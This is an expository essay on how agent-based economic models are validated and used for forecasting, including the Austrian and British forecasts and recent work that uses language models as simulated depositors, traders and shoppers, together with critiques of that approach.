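The same approach should work for economic policies, such as a limit on mortgage size, but the test covered only a simple epidemic model. The approach also makes the surrogate accurate on average across the chosen interventions, so predictions for any one of them may still be poor. To study loss aversion with a surrogate, a researcher would have to include runs with that rule switched off. Even then, an accurate surrogate may be a neural network that is no easier to understand than the simulation.

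### Rewriting the program from its description

All of these methods assume the program is correct. If it contains a mistake, statistical model checking will produce a precise estimate of the wrong number. The best check is independent re-implementation, in which a second team writes its own program from the published description, without looking at the original code, and compares the results. If the results differ, one of the programs has an error or the description leaves out something that matters.

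Small details can reverse a result. In the double auctions with random traders, whether learning raised or lowered efficiency depended on whether traders could keep drawing new prices. A second team would also have found the problem with Leitner and Wall's printed formula for the worker's share.

Blando and colleagues did part of this work for the Island model. They reorganised the original script into a new program and reproduced two of the published results. But they started from the original code and kept its random draws in the same order, so the new program could have inherited any errors. Fagiolo also worked on both the original model and the new study.

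A second team needs a complete description of the model to work from. Many modellers use a standard format called ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details), which the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2006. Birgit Müller and colleagues extended it in 2013 to ODD+D, where the last D stands for human decision-making. Modellers using ODD+D describe what agents know, what they want to achieve, how they deal with uncertainty and how they learn. They also explain why they chose a particular decision rule and what theory or data support it.

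In describing the 1,000 growers around the lake, the modeller would need to state how likely a grower is to copy a more successful neighbour, what happens if their profits are equal, and whether all growers decide at once or in turn. The modeller would also have to give evidence that real growers copy each other, or admit that there is none.

A standard description of a model makes hidden assumptions easier to find, and a successful re-implementation shows that the results follow from the rules as described. Neither shows which rules produce the results, and two correct programs can reproduce the same unrealistic behaviour.

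### Comparing causes in the model with causes in the economy

A cause inside a model may have no counterpart in the economy. In experiments with the Keynes+Schumpeter model, for example, its developers made firms better at finding new technologies, and output grew faster. This shows that innovation causes growth in the simulation. Their conclusion that "policies favoring innovation promote faster growth" is about real economies, so it needs evidence from outside the model.

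Modellers usually support claims about the mechanism by showing that the simulation reproduces known patterns in economic data. This is weak evidence because different mechanisms can produce the same patterns (equifinality). *A Method for Agent-Based Models Validation* (Guerini and Moneta, 2016) proposed a stricter test, which compares the causal relations in simulated data with those in real data.

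They applied it to the Keynes+Schumpeter model and to quarterly American data from 1959 to 2014 on consumption, investment, unemployment, output, prices and interest rates. First they made the two sets of data comparable and checked that the simulated economy had settled into stable statistical behaviour. Then they fitted the same kind of equation to each set:

$$\Gamma_0Y_t=\Gamma_1Y_{t-1}+\dots+\Gamma_pY_{t-p}+\varepsilon_t$$

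Here $Y_t$ contains the six variables in quarter $t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ contains random shocks. The matrix $\Gamma_0$ contains the variables' effects on each other within the same quarter, and the other $\Gamma$ matrices contain the effects from earlier quarters.

$\Gamma_0$ is hard to recover because correlations alone do not show which variable affects which. Guerini and Moneta used an algorithm that relies on the random shocks not being normally distributed. Suppose investment affects consumption within a quarter. Subtracting investment's effect from consumption then leaves a remainder that is independent of investment. If we instead treat consumption as the cause and subtract its estimated effect from investment, the remainder still depends on consumption. With normally distributed shocks, the remainder would be independent in both cases, so the algorithm could not identify the direction.

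Finally, Guerini and Moneta counted how many effects had the same sign in the simulated and real data. With six variables and three past quarters, there are 108 effects to compare. On average, 74% or 79% of the signs matched, depending on the estimation method. When they counted only statistically significant effects, the figures were 80% and 65%. They "guess" that this is a positive result, but say they would need scores from other models to be sure.

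A score of 65% to 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because two unrelated economies would match on about half of the signs if positive and negative signs were equally common. The score also ignores the size of the effects, so a tiny effect and a huge one count as a match if they have the same sign. As printed, the formula counts only effects from earlier quarters, although the algorithm's main task is to find effects within a quarter.

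The philosopher Tobias Henschen (2025) raises further objections in *Some problems of causal inference in agent-based macroeconomics*. He points out that at least 20% of the causal relations in either the model or the data have no counterpart in the other. More seriously, Guerini and Moneta compared only aggregates, while policies such as support for innovation act on individual firms. The Keynes+Schumpeter model reproduces the same number of known empirical patterns under four different forecasting rules, so we cannot tell from those patterns which rule real firms use.

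The algorithm also assumes that no unobserved variable affects two of the observed ones. Expectations probably violate this assumption. If people expect higher inflation, they may buy more now while firms raise their prices, and the algorithm might wrongly identify demand as the cause of the price increases. Henschen argues that economists cannot rule this out because they cannot measure expectations: survey answers are unreliable, and people in a laboratory do not form expectations from the mix of news and personal experience they rely on in daily life.

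This seems too pessimistic about measurement. In the learning-to-forecast experiments, participants earned more for accurate forecasts, so they had a reason to state what they really expected. But Henschen is right that their forecasts of a laboratory price may be a poor guide to how a firm forecasts demand. He thinks better surveys, field experiments or people's digital records might eventually solve the problem. Such data on firms' forecasts would let researchers test the forecasting rules directly, which they cannot do by comparing national aggregates.

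## Do more realistic agents make the models truer of the world?

Realistic agents are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to predict well. The economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay that economists should judge a theory by its predictions. One of his examples is an expert billiards player. A theory that assumes the player works out the angles from complicated formulas will predict the shots well, although no player does these calculations. By the same argument, the fact that managers don't solve equations is no objection to a theory that firms maximise profits.

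Friedman's argument that models should be judged by their predictions doesn't favour rational agents in particular, though economists usually cite it to defend them. Fagiolo, Windrum and Moneta, in *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, point out that anyone who cares only about predictions should be willing to change any assumption that stands in the way of better ones, and that neoclassical economists have allowed little of this. If agents who follow rules of thumb produce better forecasts, modellers should prefer them by Friedman's test. By the same test, agent-based modellers can't justify a rule by showing that it fits a laboratory experiment perfectly, unless it also improves a prediction.

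Farmer thinks it is usually much better to model how the economy actually works, but accepts that rational agents are a good approximation when a decision is easy. Children soon learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a theorist can predict their games by assuming perfect play. That assumption would be useless for chess, because nobody knows the perfect strategy. If this is right, realistic agents should improve predictions mainly where people face problems too hard to solve.

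### Predicting the effects of a new policy

To predict what a policy will do, a model needs the right mechanism, or at least one that responds to the policy as the real one would. A good forecasting record is not enough to show that it has one. The two crop markets described earlier, for example, have identical prices, but government purchases would affect them differently.

In 1976 Robert Lucas raised a related problem, which economists call the Lucas critique. Governments were using large statistical models whose equations described how people had behaved in the past. Lucas objected that people adapt to policies, so the equations may stop holding as soon as a policy changes.

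In the first crop market, for example, suppose the price has been steady at $4 and growers, who expect last season's price, bring four units to market. The government announces that it will hold the price at $5 from the next harvest. Buyers want only two units at that price. An economist who relies on the growers' old rule predicts that they will supply four units again and that the government will have to buy two. But growers who have heard the announcement plant for a price of $5 and supply five units, so the government has to buy three.

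Lucas's solution was to build models from things a policy leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences and firms' technology, and to assume that people respond rationally to each new policy. This makes the predictions reliable only if real people respond that way. An ABM whose agents follow a fixed rule of thumb has the opposite weakness, because its agents may not respond to a new policy at all.

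Farmer replies that agents following many rules of thumb, such as buying undervalued assets, copying whoever is doing best or using trial and error, will act differently when conditions change, without any help from the modeller. Regulators impose other rules, such as how banks must manage risk, and the modeller can change these when the regulation changes. For other behaviour, Farmer suggests training agents with a learning algorithm, once under the old policy and once under the new one, and switching their behaviour when the new policy starts. The growers above would then plant for $5 from the first season. However, different learning algorithms can give different answers, and the method assumes that people adjust at once, which may be as unrealistic as assuming that they never do.

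### Matching a model to data

A modeller has to choose values for a model's parameters before the model can predict anything about a real economy. ABMs often have so many parameters that some combination of values will produce almost any output, and modellers have tried several ways of using data to narrow the choice.

One method, indirect calibration, works backwards from the output. The modeller makes the agents' behaviour as plausible as the evidence allows, picks some well-established patterns, which economists call stylised facts, and keeps every combination of parameter values that reproduces them. Suppose that growers in a crop market expect last season's price, and that the only stylised fact is that a gap between the price and its usual level changes direction and halves in size each season. The modeller would then keep every combination in which buyers respond twice as strongly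 to the price as growers do ($b=2d$).

These combinations represent different economies. Government purchases of three units a season raise the long-run price by $1 if $b=2$ and $d=1$, but by only $0.50 if $b=4$ and $d=2$. Fagiolo and colleagues doubt that a researcher can learn much about a policy's effect in the real economy by comparing such economies.

The Werker-Brenner approach first uses direct evidence to limit the range of each parameter, then compares the model's output with data. If farm surveys put $d$ between 0.8 and 1.2, then the fact about price gaps puts $b$ between 1.6 and 2.4, and the purchases raise the price by between $0.83 and $1.25. The modeller keeps the versions most compatible with the data and looks for what they have in common. Here, they all imply that the price will overshoot before settling at its new level.

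This approach needs a lot of good data. Fagiolo and colleagues also warn that calibration tempts modellers to focus on what is easy to measure and leave out the rest, including how people think about their decisions. This is a problem for modellers who want more realistic behaviour.

The history-friendly approach fits a model to the history of one industry, using case studies and anecdotes as well as statistics. Franco Malerba and colleagues used it to model the computer industry's move from mainframes to personal computers. Once the model reproduces the actual history, a modeller can change the parameters to see whether events could have gone differently. Fagiolo and colleagues object that the model of the computer industry was fitted mainly to IBM, that many parameter settings can produce the same history, and that the one history we observe may not be typical.

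In roughly the last ten years, modellers have begun to use data for each agent as well as for the model's overall parameters. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona call this "initialisation". For instance, a modeller might create artificial households whose ages, incomes and locations match a census. This fairly often takes more programming than the model itself. Data assimilation goes further by estimating how quantities that nobody observes directly change over time. A well-calibrated model may produce recessions about as often as they really occur, but it can place one in 2008 only if it includes a good estimate of how imbalanced the financial system was beforehand.

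Data on individual households and firms help because national statistics contain little information. According to Farmer, they provide only about 300 quarterly observations since the Second World War, and the standard series compress to about 500 bytes. A conventional central-bank model has at least 40 or 50 parameters to estimate from these data.

### Why familiar patterns are weak evidence

For a long time, most modellers tested ABMs by checking whether they reproduced stylised facts. This is a weak test because different models can reproduce the same facts, a problem known as equifinality. In 1982, for example, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter published a model of economic growth with boundedly rational firms that search for better techniques. As Fagiolo and colleagues note, it reproduces how output, capital, labour and wages changed over time, but so do conventional growth models. The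 match gives no reason to prefer one account of how firms behave over the other.

Many stylised facts also leave out the order of events. In most countries, a few firms are enormous and many are tiny. An economy in which the same large firms dominate for a century could have the same distribution of firm sizes as one in which new firms replace them every decade. A model that reproduces the distribution could therefore be wrong about how firms grow and fail.

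The test becomes harder if a model has to reproduce many patterns at once. *Agent-based modeling and simulation for economic markets* (Jamali and Lazarova-Molnar, 2026) describes "pattern-oriented modelling", in which researchers program rival rules and compare how well each reproduces several patterns at different scales. In one example from ecology, researchers identified nine patterns in field observations of birds that eat pests on coffee farms, and used them to test theories of how the birds search for food. Economists could test forecasting rules in the same way, against prices, quantities and surveys of expectations together.

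Forecasting is an even stricter test, because a modeller cannot adjust a model to fit events that have not happened yet. The next best test is to forecast past events using only data from before they occurred. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona argue that reproducing stylised facts should be the minimum standard, and that modellers should test forecasts whenever they can.

### A housing bubble in Washington

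Axtell, Farmer and others built an early data-driven model of the housing market in Washington, D.C. Its sellers behave much like the one in Simon's 1955 article. They ask for about 5% more than similar houses have recently sold for, cut the price by about 10% if the house has not sold after a month or so, and keep cutting until it sells or they give up. Buyers assume that recent price trends will continue for a while.

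The team set the parameters of each part of the model from separate data, such as census records and property listings, without looking at the figures they wanted to reproduce, although they could easily have adjusted the parameters to fit the bubble. They then simulated the years 1997 to 2010. Farmer reports that the model produced a bubble that peaked too early and somewhat too high. It put home ownership at around 60%, when the true figure was between 65% and 70%.

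The team fed the model the actual interest rates, lending terms and numbers of people moving in and out of the city, so its output was not a pure forecast. They also experimented with these inputs. The bubble was smaller when interest rates were held at their high initial level, and it almost disappeared when lending terms were held as they were in 1997. This is useful evidence about lending, though it assumes that buyers would have formed expectations in the same way under stricter terms. Farmer describes no run in which buyers ignore past price trends, so it is unclear how much the bubble depended on their use of those trends.

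### Forecasts for Austria and Canada

Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, present what they believe is the first ABM that can compete with standard models in forecasting a national economy. It represents Austria with millions of agents and 64 industries. Each firm needs labour, capital and other industries' products in fixed proportions, taken from official input-output tables. They matched the model exactly to the economy in a chosen quarter, ran it forward many times with different random shocks, and compared the forecasts with what happened.

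Its rivals included a vector autoregression (VAR), a statistical model that predicts each variable from recent values of all of them, and a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, the type of equilibrium model that central banks use most. Poledna and colleagues scored them by root mean squared error:

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum(\text{forecast}-\text{actual})^2}$$

Errors of 1 and 3 percentage points, for instance, give an RMSE of about 2.24, slightly more than their average of 2, because squaring gives large errors more weight. Overall, the ABM's forecasts of output, inflation, consumption and investment were about as accurate as those of the VAR and DSGE models. Poledna and colleagues acknowledge that economists could improve the DSGE model, for example by adding financial frictions or dropping rational expectations.

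The Austrian agents are boundedly rational but very simple. All households and firms forecast output and inflation with the same kind of rule,

$$x^e_{t+1}=\bar x+\beta\,(x_t-\bar x)$$

where $\bar x$ is the variable's average and $\beta$ measures how strongly it persists from one quarter to the next. If inflation has averaged 2%, is now 3%, and $\beta$ is 0.9, everyone expects 2.9%. Agents estimate both numbers from past data and keep updating them. This leaves the modeller no free parameters to adjust, which is a good answer to the complaint that there are countless ways to be irrational. But it makes everyone's expectations the same, whereas participants in Hommes's forecasting experiments used different rules and sometimes switched between them.

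The Bank of Canada has a model of the same type. *CANVAS* (2022) presents it as a step towards the bank's next generation of models, since the bank's two main existing models cannot easily include realistic behaviour or detailed differences between households and firms. A later version of *CANVAS* reports forecasts competitive with those of a VAR and a DSGE model. Unlike conventional models, the bank's new model has varied households and firms, agents who learn instead of having rational expectations, and rules of thumb for setting prices and quantities within a network of suppliers. Because all of these differ at once, the model's overall accuracy does not show what the behavioural rules contribute.

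Several teams have since extended this work. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) adds housing markets, more realistic populations and better behavioural rules to the Austrian model, and calibrates it for all 38 OECD members. *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model* (Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti, 2025) applies such a model to Italy. According to Farmer, large ABMs can clearly match mainstream models, but whether they can beat them is an open question.

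### Britain's lockdown

In May 2020, Anton Pichler and colleagues, including Farmer, predicted that the pandemic would reduce British GDP by 21.5% in the second quarter of that year. GDP actually fell by 22.1%. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona say that this forecast was more accurate than those of most public and private institutions.

The team first estimated how much the lockdown would directly reduce each industry's workforce and sales. They used data on how close together people in each occupation work, an Italian list of critical industries, and a 2006 American study of how a flu epidemic would affect demand. The model then traced the knock-on effects day by day. An industry's output was the smallest of the amounts that its workers, its orders and its stocks of essential inputs allowed.

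Experts on each industry had judged which inputs were essential for two months. Steelworks need iron, coke and energy, but can do without the restaurants that run their canteens. Suppose a steelworks has enough workers for 80% of its normal output, orders for 90%, and enough iron, coke and energy for 95%. It produces 80%, even if the canteen is closed. In a model that treats every input as essential, closing the canteen would immediately stop production.

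According to Farmer, a later review found that this distinction was essential to the model's accuracy, while the parameters the team had to guess made little difference. Farmer also says the model is in a sense not agent-based, because it has "no agents making decisions".

### A forecast from one table

Jaraiz (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, asks how simple an ABM can be and still forecast well. The Austrian model has 8.8 million agents and needed 500 runs on a supercomputer, whereas Jaraiz's has about 2,000 workers and runs on an ordinary computer. Its inputs are one input-output table for a given year, the size of the workforce and a normal rate of unemployment. Firms start up where they see unmet demand and close when they run out of money. Prices move by up to half a percent a month, and agents don't form expectations. After the simulated economy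 has settled, its growth over the next 12 months is the forecast for the following year.

| Forecasts of annual GDP growth | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Austria, nine years | 1.22 on average |
| Austria, five years without a crisis | 0.42 on average |
| Sweden, years without a crisis | 0.80 on average |
| France, nine years | Too high by 2.76 |
| Germany, nine years | Too high by 3.7 |

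For comparison, Jaraiz cites an average error of 0.48 points for WIFO, an Austrian research institute, and about 1.3 points for the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for advanced economies.

The figure for Austria's calm years is less impressive than it looks, because growth usually varies little in such years and anyone who guessed the normal rate would also make small errors. Jaraiz says the model can match professional forecasters only in years when actual growth follows the path implied by the structure of production, and nobody knows in advance which years those will be.

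The results for Germany and France are a useful test of external validity because Jaraiz used the same rules and parameters in every country. The model reached a stable state for 33 of the 37 countries tried, but this stability did not make its forecasts accurate.

### Which part of the model earned the accuracy?

The British model's accuracy came fairly clearly from its data on industries and the way it linked them. Its behavioural rules contributed almost nothing, which makes sense because the government had told people what to do. Other questions about the pandemic do depend on behaviour. Pangallo and colleagues later combined the British approach with a model of infection among half a million simulated people in New York, who cut their contacts and spending out of fear. They found that this voluntary caution affected the economy about as much as a lockdown did. A model with no behavioural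 rules could have forecast the effects of a lockdown, but not what would happen without one.

It is harder to tell why the Austrian model is accurate. The reason could be the detailed starting data, the links between industries, the agents' simple forecasts, or some combination. Jaraiz's results suggest that a model can do well in calm years even if its agents form no expectations. But Jaraiz's model is a separate program with different rules for prices, firms and spending, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of expectations. Jaraiz attributes that model's bias for Germany and France partly to the way household wealth affects spending in it. If that is right, a better rule for household spending might improve the forecasts.

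A direct test would keep the Austrian model's data, industries and starting quarters, and change only the agents' forecasting rule. Agents could always expect average growth in one version and switch between rules in another, as people did in the laboratory. If all versions had about the same RMSE, that would suggest the forecasting rule contributes little to the model's accuracy. Researchers could test the network in the same way by replacing the real links between industries with random ones. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025) provides fast software for this type of model, which should make such experiments easier.

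Tests like this seem to be rare. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona urge modellers to measure how much each assumption improves forecasts and to drop complicated ones that don't help, as psychologists have begun to do with theories of choice. The review of the British forecast came close, but it singled out the treatment of inputs. Wiese and colleagues changed the behavioural rules at the same time as the housing market, the credit market and the population, so even a clear gain over the Austrian model would not show that better behavioural rules were responsible. Axtell and colleagues examined network structure in a labour-market model and found that simulated unemployment rose when they used real data on which firms workers move between. This shows that the network affects the result, but does not by itself show that the result is more accurate.

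The choice of test years also matters. If people behave much as usual in calm periods, almost any reasonable rule will forecast well, and the differences between rules may appear only in a crisis. Hommes and Poledna argue in *Forecasting economic crises* that the usual way of solving standard models suppresses the feedback through which crises develop. They built an ABM of the euro area to study the 2008 recession, the sovereign debt crisis and the pandemic. Such crises should be better tests of behavioural rules than calm years, but there are few of them.

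### From the laboratory to the field

None of these forecasting models relies much on laboratory findings. Farmer admits that agent-based modelling has so far failed to properly incorporate what behavioural economists have learned. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence for or against rules such as prospect theory or experience-weighted attraction.

Some types of behaviour appear both in experiments and outside them. Property records show sellers lowering their prices step by step, as Simon supposed, and studies find that home buyers extrapolate from past prices, as many participants in the forecasting experiments did. This supports the general form of the rules, but a modeller also needs numerical values for them, and values estimated in experiments may not hold elsewhere.

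Estimates of loss aversion from one group may not suit another, partly because people differ in experience. In a field experiment that the economist John List published in 2003, people at a sports-card show received one of two souvenirs and could swap it for the other. Inexperienced traders mostly kept what they had been given, as loss aversion would predict, but experienced traders swapped much more readily. An ABM of professional traders that used Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, which came from students, might therefore make them too reluctant to sell, though the same estimates might suit an ABM of first-time investors quite well.

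Field trials avoid some of these problems because they study people in their normal surroundings, but their results may not hold elsewhere either. Chávez-Juárez (2017), in *On the Role of Agent-based Modeling in the Theory of Development Economics*, proposes using ABMs to apply their results to new settings. Development economists have run many randomised trials, including one of PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor families whose children attended school. A modeller could build agents that reproduce a trial's results, then change their surroundings to match another region. Chávez-Juárez argues that changing the surroundings is particularly easy in an ABM, because the environment is a separate part of the program.

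A trial's average result may fit several behavioural rules that predict different results elsewhere. Suppose payments to families raise school attendance in a group of villages by ten percentage points. The money might persuade the parents of ten children in every hundred, or it might persuade the parents of only five, and each of those children brings a friend. Both rules reproduce the trial, but in a region of scattered farms, where children have no friends nearby, the first still predicts a rise of ten points and the second predicts only five.

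Chávez-Juárez recommends going back and forth between models and experiments. To test the model's rule about friends, researchers could next run a trial that pays only half of the families in each village and see whether attendance also rises among the rest. If it does not, the modeller can discard the rule before predicting what the payments would do on the farms.

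## Can language models replace hand-written behavioural rules?

The agents described so far follow rules that a modeller wrote or estimated in advance. Since about 2023, some modellers have instead used large language models, the AI systems behind tools like ChatGPT. The program describes an agent's situation in words, prompts the language model to predict what that person would do, and carries out the answer, so the modeller doesn't have to choose a formula. But the answers from most current language models vary too little to represent a real population, and it is harder to find out what led to a given decision than it is with written rules.

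### A simulated bank run

Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, simulate the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and First Republic, along with a safer regional bank. Each bank has 50 depositors, and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini makes their decisions. In every round, the program sends it a prompt for each depositor. The prompt gives the depositor's balance, risk tolerance and trust in social media, and whether insurance covers the deposit. It also gives the bank's cash, its probability of default, the share of depositors who withdrew in the previous round, and what the depositor's contacts posted online.

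The language model may choose only "withdraw" or "stay". It can add a post for other depositors to read. If its answer is invalid, the program records "stay".

Ordinary code does the rest. It pays withdrawals from the bank's cash, then sells long-term assets at a discount, and pays out at most 10% of the initial deposits per round. It then updates the bank's probability of default:

$$pd_{t+1}=pd_t+0.15\,w_t-0.01\,(1-w_t)$$

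where $w_t$ is the share withdrawn in that round. The probability rises whenever $w_t$ is above 6.25%, and the new figure goes into the next round's prompts. The code closes SVB once total withdrawals pass 25% of deposits. The thresholds are 35% for First Republic and 40% for the regional bank.

In the main run with gpt-4.1-mini, SVB failed after losing 30% of its deposits and First Republic failed after losing 40%. The regional bank lost 6% and survived. The real banks failed in the same order, but the code explains much of this match. SVB starts with the highest probability of default, and a script raises that probability further. The code would also produce the 30% and 40% losses if withdrawals hit the 10% limit every round, because SVB would pass its failure threshold after three rounds and First Republic after four.

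Rajan and Ruaño also report that 81.3% of uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with 34.5% of insured ones. These rates must measure something different from the bank totals, because no average of them could be as low as 30%. The depositor rates may include withdrawal requests that the banks did not pay.

A larger set of runs varied how panic could reach First Republic.

| Active channels | Runs in which First Republic failed |
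|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| News about SVB | 5% |
| Social networks within each bank | 5% |
| Depositors with accounts at both banks | 20% |
| Shared depositors and social networks | 65% |
| All three | 85% |

Each row covers only 20 simulation runs, so 5% is a single failure, but shared depositors and social networks clearly cause more failures together than separately. Rajan and Ruaño do not make clear whether gpt-4.1-mini made the decisions in these simulations. They repeated the simulations with a short formula that combines the bank's condition, other people's posts and recent withdrawals, and found the same main patterns. The patterns therefore don't depend on the quirks of one language model, but a modeller could also have found them without using a language model.

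The prompt also contains something close to a behavioural rule. The single-bank version includes the statement that the depositor is more likely to withdraw if the probability of default is high, if contacts are worried, or if many people withdrew last time. If panic then spreads through posts, the cause could be either what gpt-4.1-mini learned about people in training or this statement in the prompt.

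### What language models offer

A language model can respond to situations that nobody wrote a rule for, such as an unfamiliar rumour about a bank or a new policy described in the prompt. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, see this as a way to answer the Lucas critique without assuming perfect rationality. This approach works only if the model adapts as people would.

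Training on human choices should make that more likely. The best-known example is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained (fine-tuned) an existing language model on the results of psychology experiments. Centaur predicts what people do in many different experiments, as long as the task can be described in words. This is good evidence about single decisions in laboratory tasks, but it does not show that many copies of Centaur would interact the way people do.

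Rajan and Ruaño acknowledge that gpt-4.1-mini had no such training and so needs more testing. They compared it with people in one laboratory experiment, where participants chose between a fragile bank with a high return and a safer bank with a lower one, then decided whether to withdraw early. As the banks became more vulnerable, gpt-4.1-mini moved towards the safer bank, as people did. Its choices varied less than people's did, and fewer of them were odd.

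*Machine Spirits* (2026), by Saxena, Cars Hommes and others, put 15 language models into simulated asset markets. Some reproduced human results better than rational expectations did. But the language models behaved very differently from one another, so a modeller who replaces a formula with one still has to choose which to use.

### Larooij and Törnberg's objections

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies that used language models as interacting agents, and argues that language models probably make agent-based models harder to validate.

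One reason is that language models are opaque. A modeller can read a hand-written rule, but nobody can reliably work out why billions of parameters turned a particular prompt into a particular answer. Asking the agent for its reasons does not solve this. Rajan and Ruaño's single-bank prompt, for example, requires gpt-4.1-mini to give its decision before its explanation, so the explanation cannot have led to the decision.

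Language models also reproduce cultural biases. When prompted to play a member of a social group, they often produce an exaggerated stereotype. They may also reproduce a known social pattern simply because their training data include published research describing it. A simulation that matches such a pattern is therefore very weak evidence that the agents' interactions produced it.

Larooij and Törnberg mainly criticise the tests that modellers chose. Fifteen of the 35 studies relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether the agents seemed believable, and in some studies the judge was another language model. Comparisons with real data often failed to test the mechanism being studied, too. If a simulation is meant to show how an algorithm changes what people share online, the modeller needs to check whether the agents share things as people do, and it matters little whether their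 posts read like human writing.

Most of the studies also reported only one run, partly because of the cost, which is still a problem with current models. Saxena and colleagues estimate that one run with 10,000 agents and 50 periods would cost $25–70 with GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5, and $400–600 with GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 4 Argon. A sensitivity analysis with 1,000 runs would therefore cost at least $25,000.

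Larooij and Törnberg conclude that language-model simulations seem to contribute neither theory nor empirical findings, because they are too complicated to explain anything and too poorly tested to substitute for data. They suggest using the simulations to explore early ideas. This seems fair for most of the studies they reviewed, but modellers can fix poor testing, and several teams have since compared language models with people directly.

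### Do agents act on their assigned traits?

Modellers often try to create variety by giving each agent a personality in its prompt. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, tested whether such traits affect what simulated traders do. Each trader had or lacked each of four traits, and started as either a technical trader, who looked at price trends, or a fundamental trader, who looked at companies' accounts. There were 32 traders, one for every combination. They traded five American shares at actual 2024 prices and decided every ten trading days whether to change style.

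A loss-averse trader should stick with a style after losing money, and a herding trader should move to the more popular one. Traders with the third trait should switch when the other style earns more, and those with the fourth should turn to company accounts when shares look mispriced. For each trait, the table shows how often a randomly chosen trader with it scored higher on the expected behaviour than a randomly chosen trader without it, counting ties as half. A trait with no effect would give about 50%.

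| Trait | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-Chat | Qwen-2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 84% | 79% | 76% | 79% |
| Herding | 55% | 54% | 55% | 68% |
| Attention to the other style's profits | 68% | 59% | 51% | 51% |
| Attention to mispricing | 61% | 48% | 47% | 51% |

Loss aversion had a clear effect in all four language models. The two figures of 68% are only just statistically significant, and one or two such results could easily arise by chance among the table's other 12 comparisons. A modeller who gave these agents a herding trait and saw no change in the market could not conclude that herding is harmless, because the instruction may not have affected the agents' behaviour. But all four models are old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

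### Do agents vary as much as people?

Language models tend to give the most typical human answer too often. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) found that their responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess. People's guesses spread widely, while each language model's guesses clustered around one or two numbers. Making the models' answers more random only widened these clusters.

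Saxena and colleagues tested eight newer language models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They first asked how a household would respond to a 10% rise or fall in income, with seven possible answers. They gave the models 1,000 profiles of real respondents, including age, income and education. Even with these profiles, six of the eight models matched the spread of human answers less well than random answers would have. Gemini 4 Argon and GLM-5.3 Flash did much better.

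Such a failure is easy to miss if a researcher checks only whether answers are typical. Suppose that 50% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. The researcher compares one answer from a language model with one from a person, and the language model wins if its answer is the more common one among people. A language model that always answers A wins 50% of the time, but a second person in its place would win only 31% of the time. The language model therefore scores higher than a person would, although it never answers B or C, as half of people do.

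The lack of variety can change a simulation's results. Saxena and colleagues replicated a field experiment in which job applicants chose between an office job and a more flexible one at different wages. As the wage gap changed, the applicants' choices shifted gradually, while the language models' choices switched abruptly. If simulated depositors all withdraw their money at the same probability of default, the bank will have a sharp tipping point that real depositors might not produce.

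Agents can also become more alike during a run. Modellers often save computing time by having the language model summarise each agent's history. *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) reports that repeated summaries gradually reduce the differences between agents. This weakens the simulated economy's fluctuations.

Because of equifinality, a good match with group behaviour does not rule out any of these problems. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), the agents reproduced how cooperation developed in human groups, but not the spread of individual behaviour or the way people adapted to their surroundings.

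### One phrase, several beliefs

A modeller can lower the loss-aversion parameter in a formula from 2 to 1 without changing anything else in the formula. But changing a phrase in a prompt may also change how the language model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out.

Gui and Toubia demonstrated this with GPT-4o-mini and 40 supermarket products in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023). They described to the model a shopper looking at a product, and varied its price from zero to twice the normal level. When they raised the price, GPT-4o-mini also assumed that the shopper had paid more last time and that competing products cost more. They then asked both the model and about 1,000 Americans whether the shopper would buy. In the Americans' answers, purchases fell as the price rose. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, purchases rose at first and then fell, even when the price of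 zero was excluded.

The prompt does not tell the language model which of two questions to answer:

$$P(\text{buy}\mid do(\text{price}=p))\qquad\text{or}\qquad P(\text{buy}\mid \text{price}=p)$$

On the left, a researcher sets the price and holds everything else fixed. On the right, someone comes across that price, which is a clue about the shop and its other prices. Language models learn mostly from text about ordinary life, so they may well answer the question on the right when the researcher meant the one on the left.

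Specifying everything else, the obvious solution, can distort the choice. When Gui and Toubia added the price of a competing product to the prompts about Coca-Cola, the simulated shoppers always bought Coca-Cola when it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more, whereas real shoppers are less attentive. In another test, adding facts about the shopper one at a time improved predictions at first and then worsened them.

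*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), an early proposal for the method by the economist John Horton, argues that people fill in missing details too. An employer who reads that two applicants want high wages may assume that wages are high in general. On this view, the problem is one of external validity and also affects experiments with people. This is only partly true, because random assignment ensures that real shoppers in the high-price group had, on average, paid the same in the past as everyone else, whereas the simulated shopper's past changes with the prompt. In Gui and Toubia's survey, people also had to fill in missing details, and their demand still fell as the price rose.

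In the bank-run model, changing "insured" to "uninsured" could likewise make gpt-4.1-mini respond as if the depositor were also richer or better informed. The difference in withdrawals would then include the effects of wealth and knowledge as well as insurance.

### Remedies and their tests

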